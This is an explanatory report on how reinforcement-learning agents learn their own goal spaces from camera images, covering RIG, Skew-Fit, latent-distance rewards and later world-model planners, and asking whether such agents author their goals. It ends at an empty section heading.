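# Goal spaces that AI agents learn for themselves, and who authors them

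## What a goal space is and what it would mean to author one

A goal space is the set of goals that an artificial agent can represent and pursue, plus a rule for determining when the agent has reached each one. For most agents, engineers write both parts by hand. Since 2018, several research groups have built agents that learn the set from experience, either by compressing camera images or by practising behaviours until an observer could tell them apart. People still choose the robot, the learning rule and usually the room it works in, so it is unclear whether such an agent authors its goals in any meaningful sense.

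### Reinforcement learning and goals

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the position on a chessboard, and picks an *action*, such as a move. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick, a function from states to actions (or to probabilities of actions). The agent then receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

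Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that a task designer typically specifies both the reward and the state description in advance, to shape a particular behaviour. The field builds part of this into its definitions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduces Sutton and Barto's rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. The computation of reward is always part of the environment, because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have nothing left to learn.

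A reward of this kind describes one task. To train one agent for many tasks, researchers use a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(s, g), which takes the current state s and a goal g and returns an action. The reward also depends on g. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a compact code for the goal together with a function that measures progress towards it. A list of places where an object might go is therefore not yet a goal space, because it lacks a rule for how close the object must get to count as having arrived.

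The goal space is the set of possible goals. The *goal distribution* sets how likely each goal is to be chosen for practice, and the agent pursues one goal drawn from it in each attempt. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction, defining a goal space, a probability distribution over it and a separate cost function for each goal. The distinction matters for authorship because an agent that decides which of four goals to practise may have had no part in determining what those four are.

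### A robot arm, a puck and a camera

The standard example here comes from *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018). A robot arm with seven degrees of freedom has to push a small puck across a table to a target position while a camera films the scene. The arm's hand can move only within a flat rectangle parallel to the table, and each action sets the hand's velocity, up to a maximum.

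An engineer who writes the goal space by hand needs four numbers: the x and y coordinates of the hand and of the puck. A goal is a set of target values for those numbers, and the engineer measures progress by ordinary distance. If the target for the puck is the point (10, 5), in centimetres, and the puck lies at (13, 9), it is 5 cm away. The reward could be −5, or it could be 1 once the puck is within a centimetre of the target and 0 until then. Either way, the engineer has decided that the puck's position matters and its colour does not, and that a centimetre to the left counts as much as a centimetre forward. The scheme also needs a way to measure where the puck is, which is trivial in a simulator but much harder on a real table. It is also hard to apply if the number of pucks varies, because the list of numbers then has no fixed length.

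Camera images avoid the last two problems. A goal becomes a picture of how the table should look, and a picture has the same number of pixels however many pucks are in it. But comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly. On a plain table, a picture with the puck 10 cm from its target differs from the goal picture by about as many pixels as one with the puck 30 cm away, because in both cases the pictures differ only where the puck is and where it should be. The agent therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the puck is getting closer to its target.

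A learned goal space replaces the engineer's four numbers with numbers that a network learns. An *encoder* maps each image to a short vector, which is a point in a *latent space*. A second network, the *decoder*, is trained to rebuild the image from the vector alone. Because the vector is far shorter than the image, the decoder can rebuild the image well only if the vector keeps what varies from picture to picture (here, mostly the arm and the puck) and drops what stays the same, such as the table.

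A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, adds one more condition. Its encoder turns each image into a small cloud of points, with a centre and a spread, and training penalises clouds that stray from a fixed bell-shaped distribution around zero. This packs the clouds together, so a point drawn at random from that distribution will usually decode into a plausible picture of the table, quite possibly one that the camera never took. RIG, the method of Nair and colleagues, builds a goal space from this by using the random point as the goal and its distance in latent space from the encoding of the current image as the measure of progress.

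The network doesn't need to be told that there is a puck. It may not give the puck's x position a separate number, and its latent numbers may mix the puck with the arm. Training still determines what counts as a difference between two goals. In the theory of Amir and colleagues, the goal instead determines which experiences belong together. They define goals as preferences over the kinds of experience an agent might have. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route as the same, but if she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass the café from the rest. By that standard, an agent that cared only about the puck would treat two pictures as equivalent whenever the puck was in the same spot, wherever the arm was. A VAE has no such preference. It has to record the arm to rebuild the picture, because the arm takes up a lot of pixels, so a goal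 from the latent space specifies a position for the arm as well as the puck.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose the puck has four possible goals, the four corners of the table, and the agent practises each with probability 1/4. Then

H = −4 × (1/4) × ln(1/4) = ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

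(A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. The entropy above equals 2 bits.) If the agent instead practises one corner 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the entropy falls to 0.94 nats. This changes the goal distribution but not the goal space.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write Z for the goal and S for the state in which the agent ends up. Then

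I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once someone has seen the state. Take the four equally likely corners again. If the arm always delivers the puck to the right corner, a glance at the table reveals the goal, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is the full 1.39 nats. A clumsier policy might get left and right correct and leave near and far to luck. The observer is then torn between two corners, which is ln 2 = 0.69 nats of remaining doubt, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. A policy that ignores its goal gets zero. The sums would come out the same for any four distinguishable outcomes, useful or useless.

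Colas and colleagues use this identity to connect two lines of work that developed separately. Spreading practice over many goals raises H(Z), and learning to represent goals with a VAE lowers H(Z | S). On their reading, agents that do both with images increase the same quantity that other methods explicitly maximize. One of those methods is DIAYN, which learns a set of distinguishable skills with no task reward.

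### How researchers describe these agents

The people who build such systems tend to describe them as self-directed. Nair and colleagues ask how to devise a reinforcement learning system that "sets its own goals" and learns with little outside intervention or manual engineering. In RIG, setting a goal means drawing a random point from the latent distribution. Péré and colleagues write that in earlier goal-exploring systems the engineer designed the goal space by hand, "limiting the autonomy of the system", and they propose learning the space instead. They count it a success that a simulated arm exploring with a learned space can match the same arm exploring with an engineered one. This shows that an engineer no longer has to specify the goal space, but it complicates the claim of autonomy a little, because the agent has recovered roughly what an engineer would have written down.

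The survey by Colas and colleagues uses the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for an agent that is "intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master" its own goals. Intrinsic motivation here means a drive such as novelty or learning progress, with no external reward. In the full form, the agent learns codes for its goals, which codes are valid, how often to practise each one and the function that rewards progress, as well as the policy. But the survey also applies the word to any agent that selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied everything else.

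Under that broad usage, whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on where one draws its boundary. Agent57 is a reinforcement learning system that picks, at the start of each episode, how to balance curiosity against the external score. Its developers never described this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues observe that one can treat the balance as a goal, and that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism that picks the balance as part of the agent. Redrawing the boundary does not change the program, so knowing that an agent is called autotelic is not enough to determine who wrote its goals.

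In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) classify agents by where their goals come from. An agent is extrinsic if a process outside it generates its goals, autotelic if that process is fully internal, and teachable if the process is internal but other agents can influence it. They also distinguish problems in which every goal comes from one goal space from problems in which new goal spaces keep appearing. The case closest to this report's subject is an autotelic agent that "generates goal spaces from its own experience", though they add that even this agent needs an environment rich enough to keep the process going. This definition is stricter than the survey's, but it still concerns where the process runs, and a process that runs entirely inside a robot can be shaped entirely by the people who trained it.

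### What could explain a learned goal space

Suppose the puck-pushing robot has finished training, and its latent space represents many puck positions in the middle of the table but hardly any near the left edge. Four things could have produced this gap.

The designers may have produced it, perhaps by confining the hand to a rectangle that stops short of the left edge or by cropping that edge out of the camera's view. Less visible settings count as well. Nair and colleagues set the weight of the VAE's penalty to 5 after finding that values between about 1 and 10 worked well. They measured progress by straight-line distance because it worked better in practice than a distance weighted by the encoder's uncertainty.

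The cause can also be the environment, as when the table slopes and the puck drifts to the right. The environment's influence is hard to separate from that of the designers, who usually picked the table. But they do not decide everything that happens on it, such as how a puck glances off a metal hand.

Chance is another possibility. Networks start from random weights, exploration adds noise to the actions, and the practice goals are random draws. If a second run with different random numbers leaves the gap on the right instead, the first gap was probably an accident. Published results can hide such accidents because researchers average over several runs. For example, the simulation curves of Nair and colleagues are means of five runs.

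The last candidate is the agent's own history of action. The arm may have pushed the puck to the right early on and so collected more pictures of pucks on the right. Its encoder would then have learned to represent those positions well, and the arm would have drawn more of its goals from them and pushed to the right again. This explanation requires a loop from actions back to the goal space, which not every system has. In the experiments of Péré and colleagues, the learner first passively watches a collection of changes in the world, and the resulting space stays frozen while the arm practises, so the arm's history can affect which goals it learns to reach but not what the goals are. RIG does have the loop, because it starts with images from a random policy and later retrains the VAE on images that include those from practice. How much the loop contributes has to be tested by experiment.

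Chance and history are the hardest pair to distinguish, because a history can preserve an accident. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of a language-model agent on the same simulated island for thirty hours each, with identical starting files and no assigned task. Activities such as building towers and laying out patterns recurred across the runs, but the individual histories diverged. Twelve of the agents recorded a technique for jumping while moving. The thirteenth never recorded it or got onto a raised platform, and it spent most of its run arranging objects into a butterfly, a sailboat and other figures. The shared model, instructions and island cannot account for these differences. Some small accident presumably started each divergence, and the agent's notes, which survived an hourly reset of the world, could preserve its effects.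 The parallel with the puck robot is loose, because these agents trained no latent space, their starting files described them as curious and easily bored, and their interest in bowling and basketball surely comes partly from the human writing in the model's training data.

### Two readings of authorship

Whether an agent is the author of its goal space may be a causal question. On this reading, the agent is the author to the extent that its own history of action, rather than the designers, the environment or chance, explains what the space contains. Experimenters can approach the question by changing one of these sources while holding the others fixed.

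The other reading is about whether the agent can make the goals its own, wherever they came from. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, come close to this when they describe children at play, who stumble on new goals, "take ownership" of them, try to understand them and pursue them. For machines they deliberately choose a weaker definition of autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. Their reason is that an agent which decided everything alone, without regard to anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. It is much less clear what taking ownership would mean for a robot.

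The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same goal. A tutor may draw a child into building a tower she would never have thought of, and the child may come to care about the tower and keep building after the tutor leaves. The child then owns the goal, even though the tutor's influence explains why she has it. The reverse can happen with the puck robot. Its own early pushes might fully explain the gap at the left edge of its goal space, yet the robot has no way to notice the gap, let alone mind it.

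## Learning a goal space from camera images

Nair and colleagues designed RIG, short for *reinforcement learning with imagined goals*, for a robot whose users will later show it a picture of the result they want, such as a puck in one corner of a table. Nobody knows in advance which pictures the users will choose, so the robot prepares by practising on imagined goals, which it draws from its own latent space.

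### Building the latent space

Training starts with images that a camera takes while the arm moves at random. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for the task in which the arm only has to reach a position, and 10,000 for the tasks that involve a puck, a door or a ball. They don't explain the numbers, but a scene in which only the arm moves has much less variety to learn.

The designers limit what the pictures can contain by choosing what is in the camera's view and what the arm can touch. In a later version of the pushing task, *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) keeps the hand within an area of 20 by 10 cm and the puck within 30 by 20 cm. The choice of camera views can matter a lot. In a reaching task in *DUET-DINO* (2026), a model with one camera view succeeded 55% of the time and a model with two views 92%, although the two models also differed in their training.

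The next step is to train the variational autoencoder. For an image s, training minimises the loss

L = −E[ln p(s | z)] + β D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | s) is the distribution of latent points that the encoder assigns to the image s, and z is a point drawn from it. The first term is large when the decoder gives the original image a low probability, so minimising it makes the rebuilt image more accurate. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution p(z), called the *prior*. Nair and colleagues chose a unit Gaussian as the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every latent direction, because it is easy to draw new points from. The weight β, which they set to 5, controls how much the divergence counts relative to the first term.

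The weight β affects how much room each object gets in the latent space. For one latent number with centre μ and spread σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If σ is 1 and β is 5, moving the centre from 0 to 2 adds 2 nats to the divergence and 10 to the weighted penalty. Training favours this move only if it raises the picture's log-probability by at least 10 nats. Encoding the position of an arm that covers hundreds of pixels can easily do so, but encoding the position of a puck that covers a few dozen may not. A shift of 0.2 adds only 0.1 nats to the penalty, so training may give a small puck a narrow range of latent values, or none at all.

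The encodings of real images do not match the unit Gaussian exactly, so Nair and colleagues fit a second Gaussian to the encodings of the training images, with its own mean and variance for each latent number, and draw the practice goals from it. If most of the training images show the puck on the right, the sampled goals will tend to as well, so the robot's early experience affects which goals it practices. The fit also treats the latent numbers as independent. If the arm and the puck have separate numbers, a sampled goal can combine an arm position from one image with a puck position from another, even if the hand and puck would overlap.

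### Practising imagined goals

At the start of each attempt, RIG draws a latent goal z_g. The policy picks each action from z_g and the encoding of the current image, with some random noise added for exploration. After each action the robot receives the reward

r = −‖z′ − z_g‖,

where z′ is the encoding of the new image. The reward is the straight-line distance to the goal with a minus sign, so the best possible value is 0.

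Nair and colleagues had a theoretical reason to prefer the *Mahalanobis distance*, which divides each latent difference by the encoder's spread in that direction. Making this distance small amounts to making the goal probable under the encoder's distribution for the current image. But in the simulated pushing task, it did much worse than plain latent distance. The researchers suspect that very small spreads made some rewards enormous, since a spread of 0.01 turns a difference of 0.1 into 10. Plain latent distance also led to faster learning than distance between pixels. They give no separate argument for counting one latent unit the same in every direction.

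RIG also *relabels* goals to learn more from each movement. If the robot was trying to push the puck left and nudged it forward instead, the record of what the arm did and what happened next is still accurate. RIG can therefore substitute a new goal, recompute the reward and train as if the robot had been pursuing that goal. Half of the substitute goals are newly sampled from the latent distribution. The other half are states that the robot reached later in the same attempt, an idea from an earlier method called hindsight experience replay. In the pushing task, the mixture worked much better than either kind of substitute alone.

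As the policy improves, the arm reaches places missing from the encoder's training images, where the encodings can be arbitrary. RIG therefore retrains the VAE from time to time on a mixture of old and new images. Nair and colleagues also tried skipping the initial training and updating the VAE every 3,000 steps on the images collected while running the policy. This still produced a good policy on a slightly easier pushing task, whose goal region was three-quarters as wide. The robot's behaviour can therefore supply all the images from which it learns its goals, but a robot that stays near its starting position may mostly imagine goals near there.

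Some researchers who use RIG skip this step. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) compares its method with a version of RIG that has eight latent numbers, learns from a fixed set of images and never updates the VAE on new ones. The goal space therefore stays frozen during practice, as it does in the experiments of Péré and colleagues.

After practice, a user supplies a goal picture, the encoder turns it into z_g, and the policy pursues it like any other goal. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) replaced the picture with an instruction such as "move blue puck onto landmark". They trained an extra network to choose a latent goal for each instruction, with a reward based on the objects' true positions. Either way, users can ask only for what the encoder can represent. If it gives two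 pictures the same code, the policy treats them as the same goal.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

For the simulated tasks, Nair and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. RIG did better than the earlier methods they adapted for comparison and came close to an "oracle" that received the true positions of the objects. With two pucks on the table, RIG beat the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward has local optima, where every small change lowers the reward. A policy trained with two pucks also worked with one puck or none.

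These simulation scores measure how far every object, including the arm, ends up from its place in the goal picture, so a policy can improve its score without touching the puck.

In a stricter test, a real Sawyer arm pushed a puck toward a target, and Nair and colleagues measured by hand how far from the target it stopped in 15 attempts. The mean error was 4.5 cm (standard deviation 2.5 cm) for RIG and 14.9 cm (standard deviation 5.4 cm) for hindsight experience replay. A gap that large is unlikely to come from chance variation between attempts, but the standard deviations cover only that variation and don't show how much the results would differ if the robot were trained again. The comparison also put hindsight experience replay at a disadvantage, because it had to work from raw images with pixel distance as its reward.

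The real arm learned to reach positions in about 10,000 steps, or roughly an hour of robot time. Pushing took about 25,000 steps. Nair and colleagues could not automatically measure the puck during the pushing runs, so they tracked progress using the latent reward itself.

### What the latent distance rewards

To illustrate this reward with invented numbers, suppose one latent number tracks the arm and another tracks the puck. Moving the arm across its whole range changes the first by 2, and moving the puck across its whole range changes the second by 0.2. Both start at the near end, and the goal picture shows both at the far end, so the starting distance is √(2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.01.

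| Final position | Latent distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has moved | 2.01 | −2.01 |
| Only the puck is in place | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Only the arm is in place | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Both are in place | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent can remove 90% of the distance by matching the arm and ignoring the puck, but it gains almost nothing by putting the puck exactly where the user wanted it and leaving the arm where it was.

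Given enough time, an ideal learner would move the puck, because the best reward requires it. But the arm has to leave its own goal position to fetch the puck. Suppose the arm is already in place and the trip takes ten steps, each with the arm one latent unit from its goal. The penalty on each of those steps is 1.02 instead of 0.20, an extra loss of 8.2 in total. Once the puck is in place, the penalty is 0.2 lower per step, so the agent needs 41 more steps to make up the loss. A 50-step attempt leaves only 40 after the trip, so the agent does better by leaving the puck alone.

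Wang and colleagues saw this behaviour in Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that uses the same kind of reward. They put hurdles on the simulated table and chose goal pictures in which the arm and the puck were in different places. The Skew-Fit policy moved the arm to match the picture but not the puck. Latent distance can produce accurate pushing, as it did for RIG on the real arm, so the failure depends on the task. It is most likely when the arm has to take a detour to reach the puck.

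Their fix removes the arm from the images that determine the reward. They first record 2,000 images of the robot moving at random in a scene with no objects, and use them to train a network that recognises the robot's pixels. When there are objects on the table, the software deletes the background and the robot, and a separate VAE encodes the rest. Because the hand can hide the puck, a network with memory estimates the puck's position from earlier frames. With 85% of the puck's pixels missing, the network's average error was about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm without memory.

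The new latent distance followed the object's real distance much more closely in all five of their simulated tasks. The policies also finished closer to the goal than Skew-Fit's in every task except door opening, where the two performed about equally. Wang and colleagues justify the change by observing that goals in manipulation tasks usually concern movable objects. That is a fact about what people want from robots, which the encoder could not have learned by compressing images. They also trained the object encoder on scenes with the object placed at random and kept the encoder fixed during practice, so it learned nothing from the robot's own pushing.

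Larger encoders have the same problem. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) compares how far the latent code moves when only the robot's hand shifts by 5 cm with how far it moves when only the object is off target, by just enough to count as a failure. If the ratio is above 1, correcting a small error in the hand's position reduces the measured distance to the goal more than finishing the task does. The ratio was far above 1 for every image distance tested, on all nine object tasks. Planning with the original model's visual distance solved none of six such tasks. The average success rate rose to 68% with a different score, which rewarded moving the hand toward the object and then, after contact, moving the object toward its goal, but the designers had to supply that sequence.

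The arm may not be the only distraction. In *DOCK* (2026), a cost function learned for the objects alone solved 15 of 21 tasks in images without the arm, while distance between general-purpose image features solved at most nine. The background is the most likely remaining distraction.

### Goals that the robot cannot reach

A random latent point can decode into a scene that cannot exist. *TarGF* (2022) describes a VAE that generates target arrangements for a set of balls. The overall shape is usually sensible, but many of the balls overlap because nothing in the VAE's training prevents it. A robot that practises such a goal can get closer to it but never reach it.

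Other goals can be reached in some attempts but not in others. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, point out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. If the training pictures include red and blue pucks, RIG may set the goal of a red puck in the corner when only a blue one is on the table. When they gave the puck a random colour in each simulated attempt, plain RIG never improved on its initial random policy.

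Their solution is to encode the first picture of each attempt separately, as the *context*. The VAE's penalty applies to the latent numbers but not to the context, so training pushes everything that stays the same during an attempt, such as colour and lighting, into the context. To set a goal, the robot keeps the current context and draws only the latent numbers at random, so the imagined puck has the right colour and a new position. This also means that anything that never changes within a single attempt can't become a goal, because it ends up in the context.

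In simulation with random colours, this version performed nearly as well as an oracle with access to the true state. On a real arm, the same team trained it with about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects, followed by a little extra practice. The median error was 14.0 cm, against 17.1 cm for plain RIG, but this is weak evidence because each method had only ten attempts and the standard deviations were 6.9 and 8.2 cm. A comparison over 40 attempts is more convincing. In it, the object ended an average of 57 pixels from its place in the goal image, against 94 for RIG. The median error on new objects was 11.5 cm, lower than on familiar ones, probably because the new objects were easier to push or because ten attempts are too few for a reliable comparison.

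Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, try to rule out impossible goals by building physics into the VAE. They divide the latent space into variables for how objects move and variables for how the scene looks, and write constraints on the movement variables for each task. The constraints for pushing cover contact, friction and momentum, and those for picking up cover gravity and grasping. The method then draws several candidate goals and favours those that score well on both physical validity and reachability from the current state. The designers have therefore written part of the goal space themselves, as laws of motion instead of coordinates.

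Nguyen and colleagues' method had mixed results. In the reaching task, it reduced the average final distance from RIG's 0.218 to 0.120. In the pushing task, it reduced the puck's distance only from 0.144 to 0.129. Nguyen and colleagues claim the best object distance among the learned methods, but Skew-Fit achieved 0.100. They don't report how many training runs these averages cover, so the small differences deserve little confidence.

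In the same table, Skew-Fit and context-conditioned RIG both finished the pushing task with a latent distance of 0.000, so by its own measure each had reached its goal perfectly. Yet Skew-Fit had the smallest real puck error of the learned methods, and context-conditioned RIG had the largest, at 0.188. This may be because their encoders had come to give nearly every picture the same code.

### Planning towards a goal image

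Much of the image-goal research of 2025 and 2026 keeps latent distance but drops the imagined goals. The encoders are often large networks pretrained on general image collections. A *world model* predicts how each possible action will change the encoding, and a planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of a goal image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes DINO-WM and Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC as planners of this type. A person supplies the goal image, and the robot's own practice has usually shaped neither the encoder nor the goals. *GoalLadder* (2025) keeps RIG's reward formula almost unchanged and trains its encoder on what the agent sees, but a vision-language model rates the candidate goal images.

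Mylonas and Spyropoulos show how latent distance can mislead a planner even when the goal is reachable. In their simulated environment, a ball has to go through a doorway to reach a point in the next room. A picture of the ball against the wall, directly across from the goal, looks very similar to the goal picture, so the planner tends to send the ball there and leave it. The planner succeeded in 6 of 25 cases when the goal was in the other room.

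They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small extra network to adjust its codes. The training uses the fact that pictures late in a successful attempt are usually closer to success than early ones. By starting the ball near each goal and gradually moving the starting point further away, they raised success to 24 of 25 in the other-room cases and from 54% to 98% overall. The method needs no map, but it needs a signal when the ball arrives and a way to start the ball near the goal. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) builds the same idea into training from the start, by requiring latent distance to shrink along trajectories that reach the goal.

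Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, correct the ordering in another way. They disturb the actions in a recorded route by varying amounts and train the model to give larger departures from the route a higher latent cost. With one encoder, this reduced the average heading error from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees, and the planner steered a wheeled robot through places it had not seen in training. Closeness to a goal now partly reflects how many metres the robot would stray from a known path, a measure the designers chose.

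Better planning can sometimes raise success rates without a better distance measure. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, controlling a real Franka arm and given a single goal picture, succeeded 0%, 0% and 30% of the time on three groups of tasks. Adding a coarser level of planning above it raised those rates to 70%, 60% and 70%. These tasks require the robot to move temporarily further from its goal, as in the trip to fetch the puck.

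Some failures come from the world model's predictions. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calculates the latent distance from the goal for each plan's predicted and real outcomes in seven simulated manipulation tasks. With DINO-WM, the distance scored 0.94 at separating successes from failures on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is compatible with the bias towards the hand, because even a biased distance is smallest when both the hand and the object are in place. Bad predictions are also not the only problem. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2.1's distances followed the hand's real progress less closely than those of an object-based alternative, even when both used images taken after the action. RIG avoids the prediction problem because it computes its rewards from encodings of real images.

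How much the encoder matters also depends on what it is used for. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied simulated agents in mazes. The goal code fed the policy and the network that estimates the agent's chance of success, but a separate rule decided when the agent had arrived. They started with a code containing exact travel distances and added noise until it ranked distant goals in reverse order. Across sixteen settings, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the level reached with the original code. These agents worked from coordinates and recorded data, so the result may not carry over to cameras. But it suggests that an encoder matters most when it supplies the reward as well as the description of the goal, as in RIG.

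## Choosing which learned goals to practise

RIG draws its practice goals from a model of the images the robot has already collected. If a puck has left its starting spot in only 2% of those images, only about 2% of the goals will show it anywhere else. Practising these goals produces more images like the old ones, so retraining the model on them changes little. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) examined the goals RIG generated when its encoder learned only from the robot's own practice. The goals often showed the puck in its starting position, and in another task they always showed the door closed, so they gave the robot no practice at opening it.

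Their method, Skew-Fit, makes rare states more likely to become goals.

### From an objective to a loop

Pong and colleagues start from what a user would want after training. The robot should be able to reach as many states as possible, so the entropy H(S) of the states in which its attempts end should be high. But a robot that wandered everywhere at random would also meet that condition, and it would be useless to someone who wanted the puck in a particular corner. The goal should therefore determine the final state, which means that H(S | G), the uncertainty about the state given the goal, should be low. The difference between the two is the mutual information between states and goals, which has two equivalent forms:

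I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

The form on the right is easier to work with because the robot sets its own goals. Ordinary training already lowers H(G | S) by making the policy better at reaching its goals, so the remaining task is to raise H(G). Pong and colleagues note that many earlier methods ignore H(G).

With four corners as the possible goals, an engineer could simply give each a probability of 1/4. But nobody can list all the valid pictures of a table, and almost every random array of pixels is noise. Skew-Fit therefore has to work from pictures that the robot has taken. In each round, the robot pursues goals from its current model and records the states that it visits. It then gives each recorded state s the weight

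w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0,

where q(s) is the model's estimate of how common the state is. Because α is negative, rare states get larger weights. The robot resamples its records in proportion to these weights, refits the goal model to the new sample and starts again.

Suppose the robot has visited the four corners with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the model estimates these correctly. Resampling gives a corner with probability p a new share proportional to p × p^α, or p^(1+α), which is the square root of p when α = −0.5. The four square roots are 0.837, 0.447, 0.283 and 0.141, which add up to 1.708, so the first corner's new share is 0.837/1.708 = 0.49.

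| | Corner A | Corner B | Corner C | Corner D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| One round, α = −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Two rounds, α = −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.34 |
| One round, α = −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Corner A starts out 35 times as common as corner D. After one round with α = −0.5, the ratio falls to about 6. After a second round, it falls to 2.4, assuming the robot reaches every goal it sets.

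Setting α to −1 removes the imbalance at once but makes the robot more vulnerable to errors in the density estimate. If the model rates a picture as ten times rarer than it is, the picture gets ten times too much weight with α = −1 and about three times too much with α = −0.5. Pong and colleagues used −1 for simulated pushing and lifting, and −0.5 for opening doors. They also trained the model without weights for at least the first 5,000 steps, because its early estimates were unreliable.

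### Where the goals end up

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this loop makes the goal distribution uniform over all valid states, even though nobody tells the robot which states are valid. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the robot's final states have the same distribution as its goals, that the model fits this distribution exactly, and that the robot can collect unlimited samples. Every valid state must have nonzero probability at the start, and the set of valid states must have a finite volume, since otherwise no uniform distribution exists. Then any α that is at least −1 and less than 0 leads to the uniform distribution.

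In practice, the model only approximates the density. Pong and colleagues show that a round of reweighting still raises the entropy if α is close enough to 0 and the model's log densities are positively correlated with the true ones, which means the model generally assigns higher density to more common states. To prove convergence, they also assume that small changes in the goals produce only small changes in what the policy and the model learn, and that the final states are at least as varied as the goals.

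The assumption about variety matters because without it a robot could ignore its goals and stay in one place. Wang and colleagues observed something close to this when their Skew-Fit policy matched the arm to the goal picture but did not move the puck. Proposing more varied puck positions would not have helped, because the policy didn't pursue them.

The robot must also have some chance of visiting every valid state. If the table had a fifth corner that the puck had never reached, that corner's share would stay at zero for any α until random actions and near misses brought the puck there. Colas and colleagues describe this as a general limit on agents that take their goals from past states or from models of them, because the goals stay within the range of past experience. They contrast this with children, who invent goals unlike anything they have seen.

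Where the theorem applies, the final goal distribution doesn't depend on the initial one. Suppose one robot begins by pushing the puck to the right and another by pushing it to the left. They will practise different goals for a while, but both will end up drawing goals evenly from the same set of states. So the gap at the left edge of the puck robot's goal space would close if chance or the robot's early pushes had caused it, but not if the designers had kept the hand from reaching that edge.

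On the causal reading of authorship, this leaves the agent with little influence over its final goal distribution. But real training is finite, so a finished robot's goal distribution may still depend partly on its early experience. The theorem also doesn't cover the latent codes that the encoder assigns to the states, and these could differ between the two robots.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

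There is only one way to spread goals evenly over four corners, but there are many ways to spread them evenly over a continuous range, because the result depends on the coordinate used. Let x be the puck's position across the table, from 0 to 1, and let y = x². Either number identifies the position exactly. If the robot draws goals uniformly over x, half of them have x below 0.5. If it draws them uniformly over y, only a quarter do, because x is below 0.5 only when y is below 0.25. Each distribution has the highest possible entropy in its own coordinate. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the mutual information I(S; G), but it does affect H(G), which Skew-Fit maximizes separately.

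A camera can produce the same effect. If it views the table at an angle, the far half might take up only a quarter of the table's height in the picture. Goals spread evenly over that height would then put the puck in the far half only a quarter of the time.

So somebody has to choose the coordinates, or whatever determines them. Pong and colleagues chose them directly in a task where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a labyrinth. Each goal was an x and y position, so "uniform" meant evenly spread over the floor.

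With images, the choice is less visible. To estimate how common a picture is, Skew-Fit draws ten latent points and averages the probability the decoder gives the picture from each, correcting for how the points were sampled. That probability depends on squared differences between pixels, so a centimetre of movement near the camera, where the puck looks larger, probably counts for more than a centimetre at the far edge. An unusual shadow could also make a picture count as rare even if the puck was in its usual place. Probably nobody decided that near positions or unusual shadows deserved more practice. The weighting follows from the camera's position, the 48 × 48 resolution and the form of the decoder, all of which the designers fixed.

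The designers' preferences are easier to see in the tests. For the lifting task, Pong and colleagues put the object in the air in 75% of the test goals and on the ground in the rest. They presumably wanted to test lifting more than leaving the object where it was, but the robot couldn't learn that preference from its pictures.

### Experiments with Skew-Fit

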